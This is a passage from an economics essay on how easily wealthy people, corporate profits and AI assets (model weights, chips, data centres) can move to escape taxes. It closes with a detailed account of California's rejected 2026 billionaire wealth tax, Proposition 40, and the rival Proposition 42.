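Sweden taxed household wealth every year until 2007. The rate was 1.5 per cent above a threshold, but exemptions cut the average for the richest 2 per cent of households to about 0.5 per cent. The Social Democrats unexpectedly lost power in 2006, and the new government abolished the tax almost at once, so few people could have planned a move around it. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) used official records of every household's wealth, businesses and moves to compare people who had paid the tax with somewhat less wealthy people who had not.

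After Sweden repealed its wealth tax, wealthy Swedes became 30 per cent less likely to leave. But only about 0.2 per cent of the richest tenth had left each year while the tax was in force, and slightly more had moved in. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top rate by one percentage point would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. They got similar results from two Danish reforms, in 1989 and 1996, although Denmark taxed business assets that Sweden exempted.

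A one-percentage-point increase in a wealth tax is big. If wealth earns 5 per cent a year, a tax of 1 per cent of wealth takes a fifth of the income. Losing 2 per cent of taxpayers in response to an income cut of that size means migration alone contributes only about 0.1 to e in the formula for the revenue-maximising rate.

Adam Smith's warning that jobs leave with capital is partly right. When entrepreneurs who paid the wealth tax left Sweden, employment in their firms fell by 33 per cent and tax payments by 51 per cent, mostly because some of the firms closed. Other Swedish companies absorbed 45 per cent of the closed firms, and the employees lost little pay in the long run. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in the tax would cut employment across the whole economy by 0.02 per cent.

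The table follows one extra dollar that a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted to it.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra revenue if nobody reacted | $1.00 |
| Lost because people who stay save less, avoid tax or evade it | $0.54 |
| Lost because people leave | $0.22 |
| What the government keeps | $0.24 |

Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that migration matters less for policy than the reactions of people who stay. But the 22 cents lost to migration is nearly half of the 46 cents the government would keep if nobody could leave. To end up with one more dollar, it has to demand about $4.20 from the wealthy instead of $2.20. Most of the 22 cents is income and business tax that the leavers would have paid, so a wealth tax loses more revenue to migration in a country that already taxes the rich in other ways.

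All three reforms cut taxes, and people may react differently to a rise. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight?*, studied an increase in Norway's top rate. Departures among the affected households rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent in the year of the reform. Forty per cent of the households that left owned firms, and those firms' revenues fell by 12.6 per cent compared with firms whose owners stayed.

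If 2 per cent left every year, about 18 per cent would be gone after a decade, far more than the Swedish estimate implies. But some of the people who left in the first year may have been planning to go later, and if so the rate would fall. The Norwegian result is good evidence that a tax rise can cause a surge in departures, but weaker evidence about how many wealthy people would leave in the long run.

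### Moving between American states

Moving within a country is easier than leaving it, so American states should lose more of their rich residents than countries do. The sociologist Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite*, using the tax returns of everyone in the United States who reported an income of at least $1 million between 1999 and 2011. Each year 2.4 per cent of these people moved to another state, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population. Those who moved tended to go to states with lower taxes, but the effect of taxes disappeared without Florida in the data, even though the data still included Texas, which has no income tax either.

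Many people who earn a million dollars a year are lawyers, surgeons or managers who need to be near their clients and colleagues. Billionaires who live on their investments can move more easily. In 2001 a change in federal law made the estate tax bills of the richest Americans depend on which state they lived in. The economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans and found that the number living in states with an estate tax then fell by 35 per cent relative to other states. Most states still gained more from taxing the estates of those who stayed than they lost in income tax from those who left.

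The owners of AI companies are more like the Forbes 400 than surgeons. If AI concentrates income in fewer hands, studies of ordinary millionaires will underestimate how easily that income can move.

Counts of millionaires are poor evidence on whether taxes drive the rich away. Roosevelt Forward's newsletter *The Rich Don't Flee, They Bluff* (2025) points out that the number of millionaires grew by 39 per cent in Massachusetts and 47 per cent in Washington after those states raised taxes on the rich. But rising share prices could have created many new millionaires while some of the old ones left. The newsletter's evidence from New York is better because it tracks moves. Research there found no increase in departures among the rich after the city's tax rises of 2017 and 2021, and those who did leave went disproportionately to other high-tax states.

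Some moves between states happen mainly on paper. New York taxes people as residents if they keep a home there and spend more than 183 days a year in the state, so a banker may claim to live in Miami while working in Manhattan for much of the week. State auditors have used phone and travel records to check such claims.

### Leaving the United States

The United States taxes its citizens on their income wherever they live, which almost no other country does. It credits them for foreign taxes, so an American in Germany may owe little more. But an American in Dubai, which has no income tax, owes nearly the full federal tax on investment income.

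Americans can leave the US tax system only by giving up their citizenship. Those with at least $2 million of assets, or a large enough average tax bill over the previous five years, then usually have to pay an exit tax. The government treats them as if they had sold everything they own the day before they left, and taxes the gain. A founder with shares worth $1 billion that cost almost nothing would therefore be taxed on a gain of nearly $1 billion.

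| What the founder does | Tax due on leaving | Tax on selling the shares later at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in New York | None | About $238 million federal and $109 million state |
| Moves to Florida | None | About $238 million federal |
| Moves to Dubai and keeps citizenship | None | About $238 million federal |
| Moves to Dubai and gives up citizenship | About $238 million federal | None |

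Moving to Florida saves the founder $109 million, and going on to Dubai saves nothing more. A threat to leave a state over its taxes is therefore far more credible than a threat to leave the country over federal taxes.

The exit tax covers only the gain up to the day of departure, which is a weakness when a company is growing fast. A founder who leaves when the shares are worth $10 million would pay about $2 million. If the shares were later worth $1 billion, the United States could not tax the rest of the gain. Eduardo Saverin, a co-founder of Facebook, gave up his American citizenship in 2011, some months before the company went public. Anyone who expected AI shares to rise a hundredfold would have good reason to leave early, although they would lose the right to live in the United States, and American heirs would owe 40 per cent on large gifts from them.

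Other countries tax people by residence and use exit taxes to slow the outflow. Germany taxes the gain on shares when the owner of at least 1 per cent of a company moves away. Norway tightened its exit tax after the departures that Blandhol studied, and since 2024 people who leave have had to pay within twelve years. An exit tax may also deter some entrepreneurs from settling in the country, and a study of departures would not count them.

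### Britain's change of 2025

Until April 2025, foreigners living in Britain could claim to be "non-domiciled", meaning that their permanent legal home was elsewhere. These "non-doms" paid British tax on foreign income only if they brought the money into the country. Newcomers now pay no tax on foreign income for four years and then pay like everybody else. After ten years in the country, their estates also owe inheritance tax on what they own abroad.

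The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, expected about 25 per cent of non-doms with offshore trusts to leave, and 12 per cent of those without, according to Eastern Eye's *Tax reforms may push wealthy non-doms to exit UK*. In August 2025, early payroll data broadly matched the forecast for people with trusts, according to Bloomberg's *Preliminary UK Tax Data Eases Worries of Non-Dom Exodus, FT Says* (2025). Payroll data are a rough guide because they may miss people who live on investments.

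The newest tax records, from July 2026, cover the year before the new rules began, so they do not show how non-doms responded once the rules took effect. About 73,400 people claimed non-dom status in 2024–25, only 400 fewer than the year before, according to figures quoted by Tax Research UK. Around 9,000 people dropped out of the category and 8,600 joined, while the tax that non-doms paid rose 9 per cent to £13.6 billion, according to Investment International's *Tax generated by non-doms rises as exits continue*. Simmons, who had predicted an exodus in the Spectator, notes that tax returns for the first year of the new rules will not be available until well into 2027. Those returns will still not give a full count of departures, because people do not have to tell the tax authority that they have left, as a Treasury minister explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (HM Treasury,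 2025).

Other estimates count the wealth of the people who leave. *UK loses £120bn as super-wealthy flee* (Carey, 2026) includes the steel magnate Lakshmi Mittal, worth more than £30 billion, among the departures. The £120 billion is personal wealth, not lost tax. Britain has no annual wealth tax, and the old rules exempted most of what non-doms earned abroad, so the Treasury may have been collecting little on many of these fortunes. It does lose whatever it could have collected from them under the new rules.

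Britain's business secretary accepted in November 2025 that tax changes were part of the reason some wealthy people had left. Two days later the Treasury increased its estimate of what the non-dom tax reform would raise over several years to £39.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *UK Expects Bigger Non-Dom Tax Take Despite Billionaire Exodus* (2025). The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) still expected extra revenue in October, although it said it was highly uncertain how much would come from the temporary low tax rate for non-doms who bring past foreign income into Britain.

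The threat of departures has already changed policy. In January 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, made the temporary low rate more generous after non-doms complained about the reform. Before the budget that November, the government reportedly considered an exit tax and dropped it. Nobody can tell how many of the people who stayed would have left without these concessions.

### Profits that move on paper

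A company can shift its profit abroad without moving any staff. Suppose it makes a profit of 80 from French customers, and France taxes profits at 25 per cent, so it owes 20. The company sells its software rights to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. The French branch then pays the subsidiary 70 a year to use the software, which cuts the French profit to 10 and the tax to 2.5. Tax authorities can object that 70 is too much, but they struggle to prove it when no outsider buys the same rights. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

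The global minimum tax is supposed to limit the gain from shifting profits. It requires large groups to pay at least 15 per cent in each country where they report a profit. If a haven taxes less than that, it can collect the difference itself. If it does not, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. In the example, one of these governments would collect 10.5 on the 70, bringing the total bill to 13. The company would still save 7 by shifting profit, down from 17.5.

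American companies have escaped much of the global minimum tax. The United States supported the tax in principle but never passed the laws to apply it, according to Fenwick's *What OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals*. In 2025 Congress drafted a tax on investors from countries that collected top-up taxes from American groups, but dropped it once the G7 countries agreed to exempt those groups. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025).

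For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with American headquarters no longer have to pay top-up taxes to other countries on profits they book in a haven (EY, 2026). They still owe any top-up tax that the haven itself charges. RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026) reported in August that those domestic taxes remained in force.

The United States has a minimum tax on foreign profits, at 12.6 per cent, but it applies to a company's total foreign profits rather than to each country's separately. Suppose an American company earns 100 in Germany, where it pays 25 in tax, and 100 in a haven, where it pays nothing. The American tax on 200 is 25.2, and the company can deduct 90 per cent of the German tax, or 22.5. It therefore pays the United States 2.7 because of its haven profits. If the haven charged its own top-up tax, it would collect 15.

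Whether American companies still pay the minimum therefore depends largely on the havens. Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have introduced domestic top-up taxes, which keep the minimum at 15 per cent for these companies too. The exemption makes a haven without such a tax more attractive to them, and a haven that has one might gain by dropping it. This is the problem Bednar described, in which one member's good alternative weakens an agreement for everyone. The best-known AI developers have American headquarters, so the exemption covers many of the profits that governments hope to share.

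### Model weights, chips and power

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and they are easier to move than any other asset an AI company owns. A very large model takes up roughly a terabyte, which can be copied in about 13 minutes over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company can take its model to another country and still have it in the first.

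Export rules do little to stop developers from moving model weights abroad. In January 2025 the US government announced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it abandoned them in May, before companies had to comply. Developers guard their weights for commercial reasons, because a company that lost control of a copy could lose much of its value.

A model earns money only when it runs on chips, and owners can't move data centres nearly as freely as models. By industry estimates in 2025, a large AI data centre cost around $50 billion per gigawatt of power, more than half of it for chips. Owners can fly the chips elsewhere, but the buildings, substations and power lines have to stay. In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the world's largest group of data centres in northern Virginia, said that connecting a large new site could take up to seven years. Some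 developers have avoided such waits. That same year, xAI brought mobile gas turbines to its first site in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running about four months after starting work.

Suppose a company's chips will earn 100 a year for five years and then be obsolete. If the company moves them to a site that will have no power for two years, they will earn 300 instead of 500. The company therefore does better to stay as long as the government takes less than 40 per cent of the chips' income. Once the chips are obsolete, though, the company can put their replacements elsewhere. A government can tax a data centre heavily for a few years, but it risks losing the next investment, and companies can point this out from the start.

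If the company left, somebody else would want the site's grid connection, especially when connections are scarce. That lowers L, because a government that can easily find another tenant has less reason to give way to the current one.

At least 36 American states offer tax breaks to attract data centres, and Virginia's sales tax exemption for servers and other equipment cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year. Many of Virginia's data centres might have come anyway, since the state already had the fibre-optic cables and the customers.

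Most computing power for AI is in the United States. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, about 75 per cent was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The list covered only a fraction of the world's total, but the United States also leads in electricity use by data centres of all kinds. The International Energy Agency estimated that the country accounted for 45 per cent of this use in 2024, China 25 per cent and Europe 15 per cent.

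The Gulf states are the most ambitious newcomers. The United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and the Saudi company Humain plans several gigawatts by the 2030s. These figures are targets, and they depend on advanced chips that American companies have needed a licence to sell to the two countries since 2023. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, G42's full allowance would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity.

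China faces tighter limits. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, but kept its ban on selling the newest chips there.

These rules restrict owners as well as foreign governments. An American company that wanted to move its chips to Abu Dhabi to escape American taxes would first need the US government's permission. Once the chips had arrived, they would be exposed to conflict in the region, such as the one that raised world energy prices in 2026, and the host government could change its terms.

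### When OpenAI said it might leave Europe

In May 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which regulates AI according to how risky its use is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law would classify systems like ChatGPT as "high-risk", which would bring many extra duties.

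European politicians objected that their laws were not negotiable. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. In September the company announced that it would open an office in Dublin, and later opened others in Paris, Brussels and Munich.

The threat looks like a bluff, but the law still moved in the direction OpenAI wanted. The final version, passed in 2024, did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. Their developers have lighter duties, such as documenting how they trained a model, and must run extra tests on the most powerful ones. *Time* magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for such a change in 2022, well before Altman spoke. The French and German governments, which wanted to protect their own AI companies, also pushed for lighter rules in late 2023. Altman's remark was probably the least important of these pressures.

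Italy had just tested the opposite threat. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Italy could not reach OpenAI's model, which ran on servers abroad, but it could cut the company off from Italian customers. A government can keep a company out of its market even if it cannot stop the company from moving its assets.

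Both disputes were about rules, not tax, so they bear more on who has power over AI than on who receives the income. A company would rarely give up a whole market to avoid a moderate tax.

### A private city and computers in orbit

Some owners want new places to go. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt to create one. Honduras passed a law in 2013 allowing private investors to run zones with their own courts and regulations and low taxes, and Próspera opened under it in 2020. It has a residential tower, medical clinics and a few hundred registered businesses, but its permanent population is small.

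In 2022 a new Honduran congress repealed the law. The company behind Próspera argued that treaties and the original agreement guaranteed its rules for fifty years, and filed a claim for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's annual output. Honduras then withdrew from the international convention under which the company had brought the case, and in September 2024 its supreme court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first, and let the case continue. In late 2025 Hondurans elected a president from the party that had created the zones.

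Próspera's investors have found that one government's promise does not bind the next. Their protection depends on other states' willingness to enforce a treaty, so a zone meant to free people from governments still relies heavily on them. Americans who move there also remain subject to US federal tax. Even so, the risk of a claim as large as a third of national income may make other poor countries hesitate to cancel a zone they regret, which gives the zone's owners some leverage that ordinary investors lack.

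Data centres in orbit are at an earlier stage. In May 2025 a Chinese group put twelve computing satellites into orbit. That November the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip, while a large data centre on the ground may have a hundred thousand. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre.

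Data centres in orbit would have almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection. The difficulties include the cost of launches, repairs, and getting rid of heat without air or water. Google's researchers estimated that running costs could be comparable to those on the ground only once launch prices fall to about $200 a kilogram, perhaps by the mid-2030s.

Owners who moved data centres into orbit would still be subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a satellite stays under the jurisdiction of the country that registers it, and states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. Owners might register their satellites in a small country with light rules, as shipping companies do, but they would still need a launch, and most of the world's launch capacity is in the United States and China.

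### From the easiest to the hardest to move

The table's order is a judgement, because nobody has measured all of these on one scale. The gaps at the top and bottom are wide, but the middle rows are close enough that a change in the law could reorder them.

| | How it leaves | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model weights | A copy takes minutes | The owner's fear of theft, and the need for chips to run the model |
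| 2. Reported profits | A contract between subsidiaries | Top-up taxes of 15 per cent, where havens charge them |
| 3. Rich people, between American states | A new home and a changed address | Family, work and residence checks |
| 4. The next data centre | The company chooses another site | Scarce power and, abroad, American chip licences |
| 5. Rich people, between countries | Emigration | Family, visas and exit taxes |
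| 6. An American fortune, out of federal tax | Giving up citizenship | A tax on all gains to date |
| 7. Installed chips | Air freight | Years without power at a new site, and chip licences |
| 8. Buildings, power plants and grid connections | They cannot leave | |

The assets at the top of the table earn little without the ones lower down. Model weights need chips and electricity, and profits come from customers, most of whom will never move. A government that has either the data centres or the customers can therefore still tax some of the income after the model and the profits have gone elsewhere. Many poorer countries have few of either, so they have little to bargain with.

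## California's vote on taxing billionaires, 2026

California is home to most of the leading American AI companies and many of their owners, who could move to another state far more easily than leave the country. In November 2026, about 53 per cent of the state's voters rejected Proposition 40, which would have charged every billionaire who lived there on 1 January 2026 a one-time tax of 5 per cent of their net worth.

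Proposition 40 was a health funding measure, not an AI measure. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, proposed the tax to replace some of the money that Congress had cut in July 2025 from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Ninety per cent of the revenue would have gone to health care and most of the rest to education and food aid. The tax applied to all billionaires, whatever business had made them rich.

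In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) counted 250 billionaires in the state in July 2026, with a combined wealth of $2.3 trillion, about half of California's annual output. Technology accounted for 73 per cent of billionaires' wealth at the end of 2025. Their fortunes had grown by 144 per cent in three years, which Boll and colleagues attribute to the AI boom.

### Closing the exit

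Owners who see a tax coming have time to leave. Boll and colleagues estimate the possible loss by scaling the 35 per cent fall in the number of billionaires that Moretti and Wilson found in states with estate taxes. Those taxes averaged about 8.25 per cent, so a 5 per cent tax announced well in advance might drive away 5/8.25 × 35, or about 21 per cent of the tax base.

The drafters therefore set the residency date at 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Someone who lived in Palo Alto on that date and had $10 billion on 31 December, when the state would have measured net worth, would have owed $500 million even if they had moved to Miami in February. In the game, leaving after 1 January would not have raised E for anyone trying to avoid this tax.

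Owners had a short time to act before the residency date. The Hoover Institution's *Prop 40*, a critical guide for voters, counts 77 days from the first filing of the proposal. Boll and colleagues count about five weeks from 26 November 2025, when the final text came out. Buying a house elsewhere would not have been enough, because California bases residency on where people actually live and work.

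The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* shows how the drafters tried to block other ways of avoiding the tax. The tax would have covered assets anywhere in the world, except most pensions and directly owned real estate. Large gifts made after 15 October 2025 would have counted as the giver's wealth, and new pledges to charity would not have reduced the tax owed.

Founders with valuable shares in a private company but little cash could have signed a contract to postpone the tax. They would then have paid the state 5 per cent of whatever they later took out of the company, even if they no longer lived in California.

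### Page, Brin and Zuckerberg

Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, began cutting ties with California before the deadline. Together they held almost a quarter of the state's billionaire wealth. The Hoover Institution counts them among six billionaires who publicly left in time, taking $536 billion out of the tax base. A 5 per cent tax on that wealth would have come to about $27 billion.

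Boll and colleagues doubt that most of these moves would have worked. Brin reportedly divided his time between Nevada and California and still went to work in Silicon Valley at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Page had spent little time in California since late December, so Boll and colleagues consider him the only one of the four richest who might have convinced the tax authority that he had left. The tax was defeated, so no court will have to decide. The Hoover guide argues that billionaires who were certain of winning their residency disputes would not have needed to spend so much to defeat the measure. That is reasonable, but it also suggests that some of the departures the guide counts were less secure than its revenue estimate assumes.

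Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also seemed likely to leave California. He had bought property in Florida, and Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* reported that he had announced a move there in early February. But he was almost certainly a California resident on 1 January, so moving would not have exempted him from the tax.

In October, Meta disclosed a deal in which Zuckerberg promised to stay in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". In return he would receive non-voting shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

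A founder with 52 of a company's 100 votes who had to sell a twentieth of his shares to pay a tax would have 49.4 votes left and could lose control. If he sold non-voting shares instead, he could pay the same tax and keep all 52 votes. The deal would have let California take some of Zuckerberg's wealth without reducing his power over one of the world's largest AI developers. It also made any later threat to leave the state less believable, although he made his promise to Meta, not to California.

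### Would the state have come out ahead?

Boll and colleagues expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. One of them, Emmanuel Saez, had advised the measure's drafters, unpaid, on its design and on estimating its revenue. The group took 5 per cent of $2,307 billion and subtracted a tenth for avoidance and evasion, which left $104 billion. If Page and three less wealthy billionaires had left in time, the figure would be $89 billion.

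Joshua Rauh, Benjamin Jaros and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, expected the tax to raise far less. Liberty Lens sets out the steps in an earlier version of their work. They excluded real estate and people who had left before the proposal appeared, most importantly Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, which gave an estimate of $94 billion. Removing the six departures lowered it to $67.5 billion, and using studies of European wealth taxes to allow for people who had left quietly lowered it to about $40 billion.

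Their latest version estimates that the tax would raise about $30 billion, a figure chosen partly to allow for the risk of defeat in court. It also estimates that the state would lose $38.9 billion overall, because billionaires who left would stop paying California income tax. The earlier version estimated a net loss of $24.7 billion, and the Hoover voter guide still used the older figures.

The two teams broadly agree that billionaires pay little income tax relative to their wealth. Boll and colleagues estimate $3.2 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of wealth, and the Hoover range starts at $3.3 billion. The very richest pay even less. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin each took a salary of $1, sold no Alphabet shares and received no dividends. Each owed 13.3 cents a year in state income tax on that salary, while his share of Alphabet's profits over the three years was about $10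 billion.

Boll and colleagues think the Hoover team overstates what California would lose if Page and Brin moved, because the team assumes that people's income tax rises in proportion to their wealth. Estimates of the total loss also depend on how many years of lost revenue are included.

The Hoover team assumes that the lost income tax never comes back. To compare a permanent loss with a one-time gain, economists divide the yearly loss by an interest rate adjusted for growth. At 1.5 per cent, the rate Boll and colleagues say the Hoover team used, losing $1 every year for ever equals losing $67 now. A net loss of $38.9 billion after collecting $30 billion implies lost income tax worth about $69 billion, or roughly $1 billion a year.

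The table applies both assumptions about time to each forecast, in billions of dollars. The five-year column ignores interest.

| Forecast | Wealth tax collected | Income tax lost each year | Net gain if the loss lasts five years | Net gain if it lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boll and colleagues, main estimate | 104 | 0.15 | 103 | 94 |
| Boll and colleagues, if more people leave | 89 | 0.51 | 86 | 55 |
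| Rauh, Jaros and colleagues, latest version | 30 | about 1 | 25 | −39 |

The estimates of $104 billion and $30 billion differ because of different assumptions about who had already left. Assuming departures are permanent turns the Hoover team's gain of $25 billion into a loss of $39 billion, but the other two forecasts stay positive. The Hoover team's loss also depends on the interest rate, and at 3 per cent it would shrink to about $4 billion.

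How long departures would last depends on whether billionaires believed that California would tax their wealth only once. Boll and colleagues argue that leaving permanently in response to a one-time tax makes no economic sense. If no new tax followed, some people would come back and new companies would create new fortunes. Liberty Lens replies that nobody could rely on the tax being levied only once. The measure would have permanently lifted a limit of 0.4 per cent on taxes of this kind, and California had already extended a temporary income tax rise from 2012. Bedasso described the same commitment problem in South Africa.

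If billionaires stay away because they expect more wealth taxes, a forecast that includes their departure should also include the revenue from those taxes. Using studies of Spain and Switzerland, Boll and colleagues estimate that a permanent tax of 1 per cent a year would shrink the tax base by 10 per cent and still raise 88 per cent of what it would if nobody moved. On a tax base of $2.3 trillion, that is about $20 billion a year. The Hoover result therefore requires billionaires to go on fearing a tax that California never introduces, which they might well do for a decade but would have to do permanently. The European estimates are an uncertain guide, because they come from millionaires rather than billionaires.

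A fall in business activity could add to the loss. The Hoover guide predicts that founders who leave will create jobs elsewhere. But companies would keep paying California's corporate tax wherever their owners lived, because the state taxes them according to their sales in California. Despite the proposed tax, California's start-ups attracted 82 per cent of American start-up investment in the first half of 2026, up from 60 per cent in 2025. Most of that increase came from a few very large investments in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about smaller firms.

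The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's nonpartisan budget adviser, estimated in *Proposition 40* (2026) that the tax would raise "tens of billions of dollars" over several years and probably reduce other revenue by less than $1 billion a year. In December 2025 it had called such a loss likely and put it at hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025). The 2026 estimate is compatible with either side's position, because a loss of $0.9 billion a year would be worth $60 billion if it lasted forever, which could be more or less than the "tens of billions" raised.

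### The deal that failed in June

Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw a measure after it qualifies for the ballot, so they can use it as a threat in negotiations. The union tried to do this, offering the governor, Gavin Newsom, a smaller tax. The union's chief of staff said it was open to other solutions, according to Ballotpedia.

His office refused. A spokesperson said that scaling back the tax would not remove its "fundamental flaws", and that a tax in one state alone would take money from schools and clinics, according to California Insider's *California billionaire tax qualifies for November ballot*. By the 25 June deadline, sponsors had withdrawn six other measures after reaching deals, Ballotpedia reported, but the billionaire tax stayed on the ballot.

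Opponents of the tax had put forward two rival constitutional amendments through Building a Better California, a committee that Brin largely funded. Proposition 41 would have required regular audits of new special taxes, and Proposition 42 would have banned new taxes on personal assets. If either conflicted with the billionaire tax and won more "yes" votes, the courts could have blocked the tax even if a majority had approved it.

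In the bargaining game, both sides would have done better to settle before paying for a campaign. Perhaps they didn't because they disagreed about who would win. As late as October, a University of California, Berkeley poll found 45 per cent of registered voters in favour of the tax, 43 per cent against and 12 per cent undecided.

### The votes and the money

California had not published certified results by early December. The state has until 11 December to certify them, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). The table shows the state's count on the evening of 9 November, as Newsweek reported it.

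| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 40, the billionaire tax | 5,159,356 (47.1%) | 5,789,026 (52.9%) |
| Proposition 42, the ban on such taxes | 5,612,642 (51.7%) | 5,244,738 (48.3%) |

The Associated Press declared Proposition 40 defeated that day. On 13 November, with about 96 per cent of ballots counted, it reported that Proposition 42 had passed with just over 51 per cent of the vote, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*.

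Opponents of the tax raised about ten times as much as supporters. Building a Better California, a committee opposing the tax, raised more than $333 million, and Brin gave more than $100 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026). The committee also paid for the campaigns for Propositions 41 and 42, so how much it spent on each measure is unclear from its total. Campaigns on the state's 14 propositions spent nearly $1 billion altogether, a record for state ballot measures, according to Turlock Journal's *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions* (2026).

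If Brin's fortune was about $280 billion, half of what he and Page held together, the tax would have cost him $14 billion. A donation of $100 million is 0.7 per cent of that, so it was worth making if it lowered the chance of having to pay by one percentage point. Because the residency date had already passed, it was harder for owners to escape the tax by leaving. This gave them more reason to use voice, like the company in the earlier example that could not move cheaply.

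### What Proposition 42 now forbids

The amendment bans new state taxes on owning personal property, which includes shares, business interests, intellectual property, digital assets and retirement accounts. It applies to taxes that take effect on or after 1 January 2026. California can still tax real estate, income and profits from selling assets. Existing taxes on personal property, such as the yearly fee on the value of a car, can continue.

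Proposition 42 also bans new state taxes that depend on a person's conduct or status before the tax took effect, except in state-declared emergencies. The residency date in Proposition 40 was such a rule. If California later repealed the ban on wealth taxes but kept the ban on retroactive taxes, it would have to give billionaires notice of any new wealth tax. On Boll and colleagues' estimate, the state might then lose about a fifth of the tax base before collecting anything.

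Voters would have to amend the constitution again to allow a wealth tax. This is a serious obstacle for the legislature, which cannot amend the constitution alone, but a smaller one for a union with the money to collect signatures, because Proposition 40 was itself a constitutional amendment and a new version could also repeal the ban. Proposition 40's supporters have said they will return in 2028 if patients are not protected.

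Supporters of Proposition 42 presented it as protection for ordinary savings. In the official voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Proposition 42*), they wrote that about 80 per cent of Californians have some retirement fund or savings, and they listed firefighters, teachers and veterans among those who would benefit. The union replied that this was a trick to protect about 200 billionaires. The amendment protects both ordinary savers and billionaires, but no measure on the 2026 ballot proposed taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

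### What decided it

In the simple voting model behind Boix's argument, a tax on 250 people that pays for the health care of millions should win easily. The California measure lost by about 630,000 votes, so it would have passed if about 3 per cent of voters had switched sides. Several factors probably each moved that many voters, and any one of them could have decided the result.

Newsom and other critics mainly argued that the tax would drive billionaires out of California. People could no longer escape the tax itself by leaving, but voters could still worry that the state would lose future income tax revenue. That worry was easy to exaggerate, because the top 1 per cent of earners pay 40 to 50 per cent of California's income tax but billionaires pay only 2.4 per cent. Threats to leave usually influence policy out of public view, but these departures were in the news for months, and opponents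 could point to them as proof.

Campaign money paid to spread this argument, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the threat. The tax lost support late in the race. If everyone else had voted as they told the Berkeley pollsters, undecided voters would have had to vote almost five to one against it to produce the final result. But undecided voters often reject ballot measures, and the people who vote differ from those who are merely registered. Proposition 42 won only narrowly despite having far more money behind it, so money did not guarantee a large majority.

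Newsom's opposition may have mattered most to Democrats, who also heard Senator Bernie Sanders campaign for the tax across the state. Knowing how many Democrats Newsom persuaded would require comparing their support for the tax before and after they learned his view.

Planned Parenthood, the California Medical Association and the state's associations of clinics and school boards opposed the tax, though they might have expected to benefit from it. Doubts about its design best explain their opposition. ABC News reports that members of the opposing coalition worried about how the state would divide the money and how the tax would affect the state budget.

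The tax could have left schools worse off. They normally receive about 40 per cent of the state's main budget fund under a constitutional guarantee, but that guarantee would not have applied to the new tax. If the tax had raised $30 billion, as the Hoover team forecast, education and food programmes would have shared at most $3 billion. If the state had also lost $1 billion a year in income tax, schools could have lost about $400 million a year and been worse off within eight years, even with the whole $3 billion. On Boll and colleagues' main estimate, education and food programmes would have shared about $10 billion, and schools would have lost only about $60 million a year.

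Founders also worried about the rule for private companies, which presumed that a person's ownership share was at least as large as their share of the votes. Someone with 10 per cent of the shares and half the votes in a company worth $10 billion would have owed $250 million in tax, based on a $5 billion stake, unless they could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that this was too much. Founders of AI start-ups often hold extra votes, so the rule could have affected many of them.

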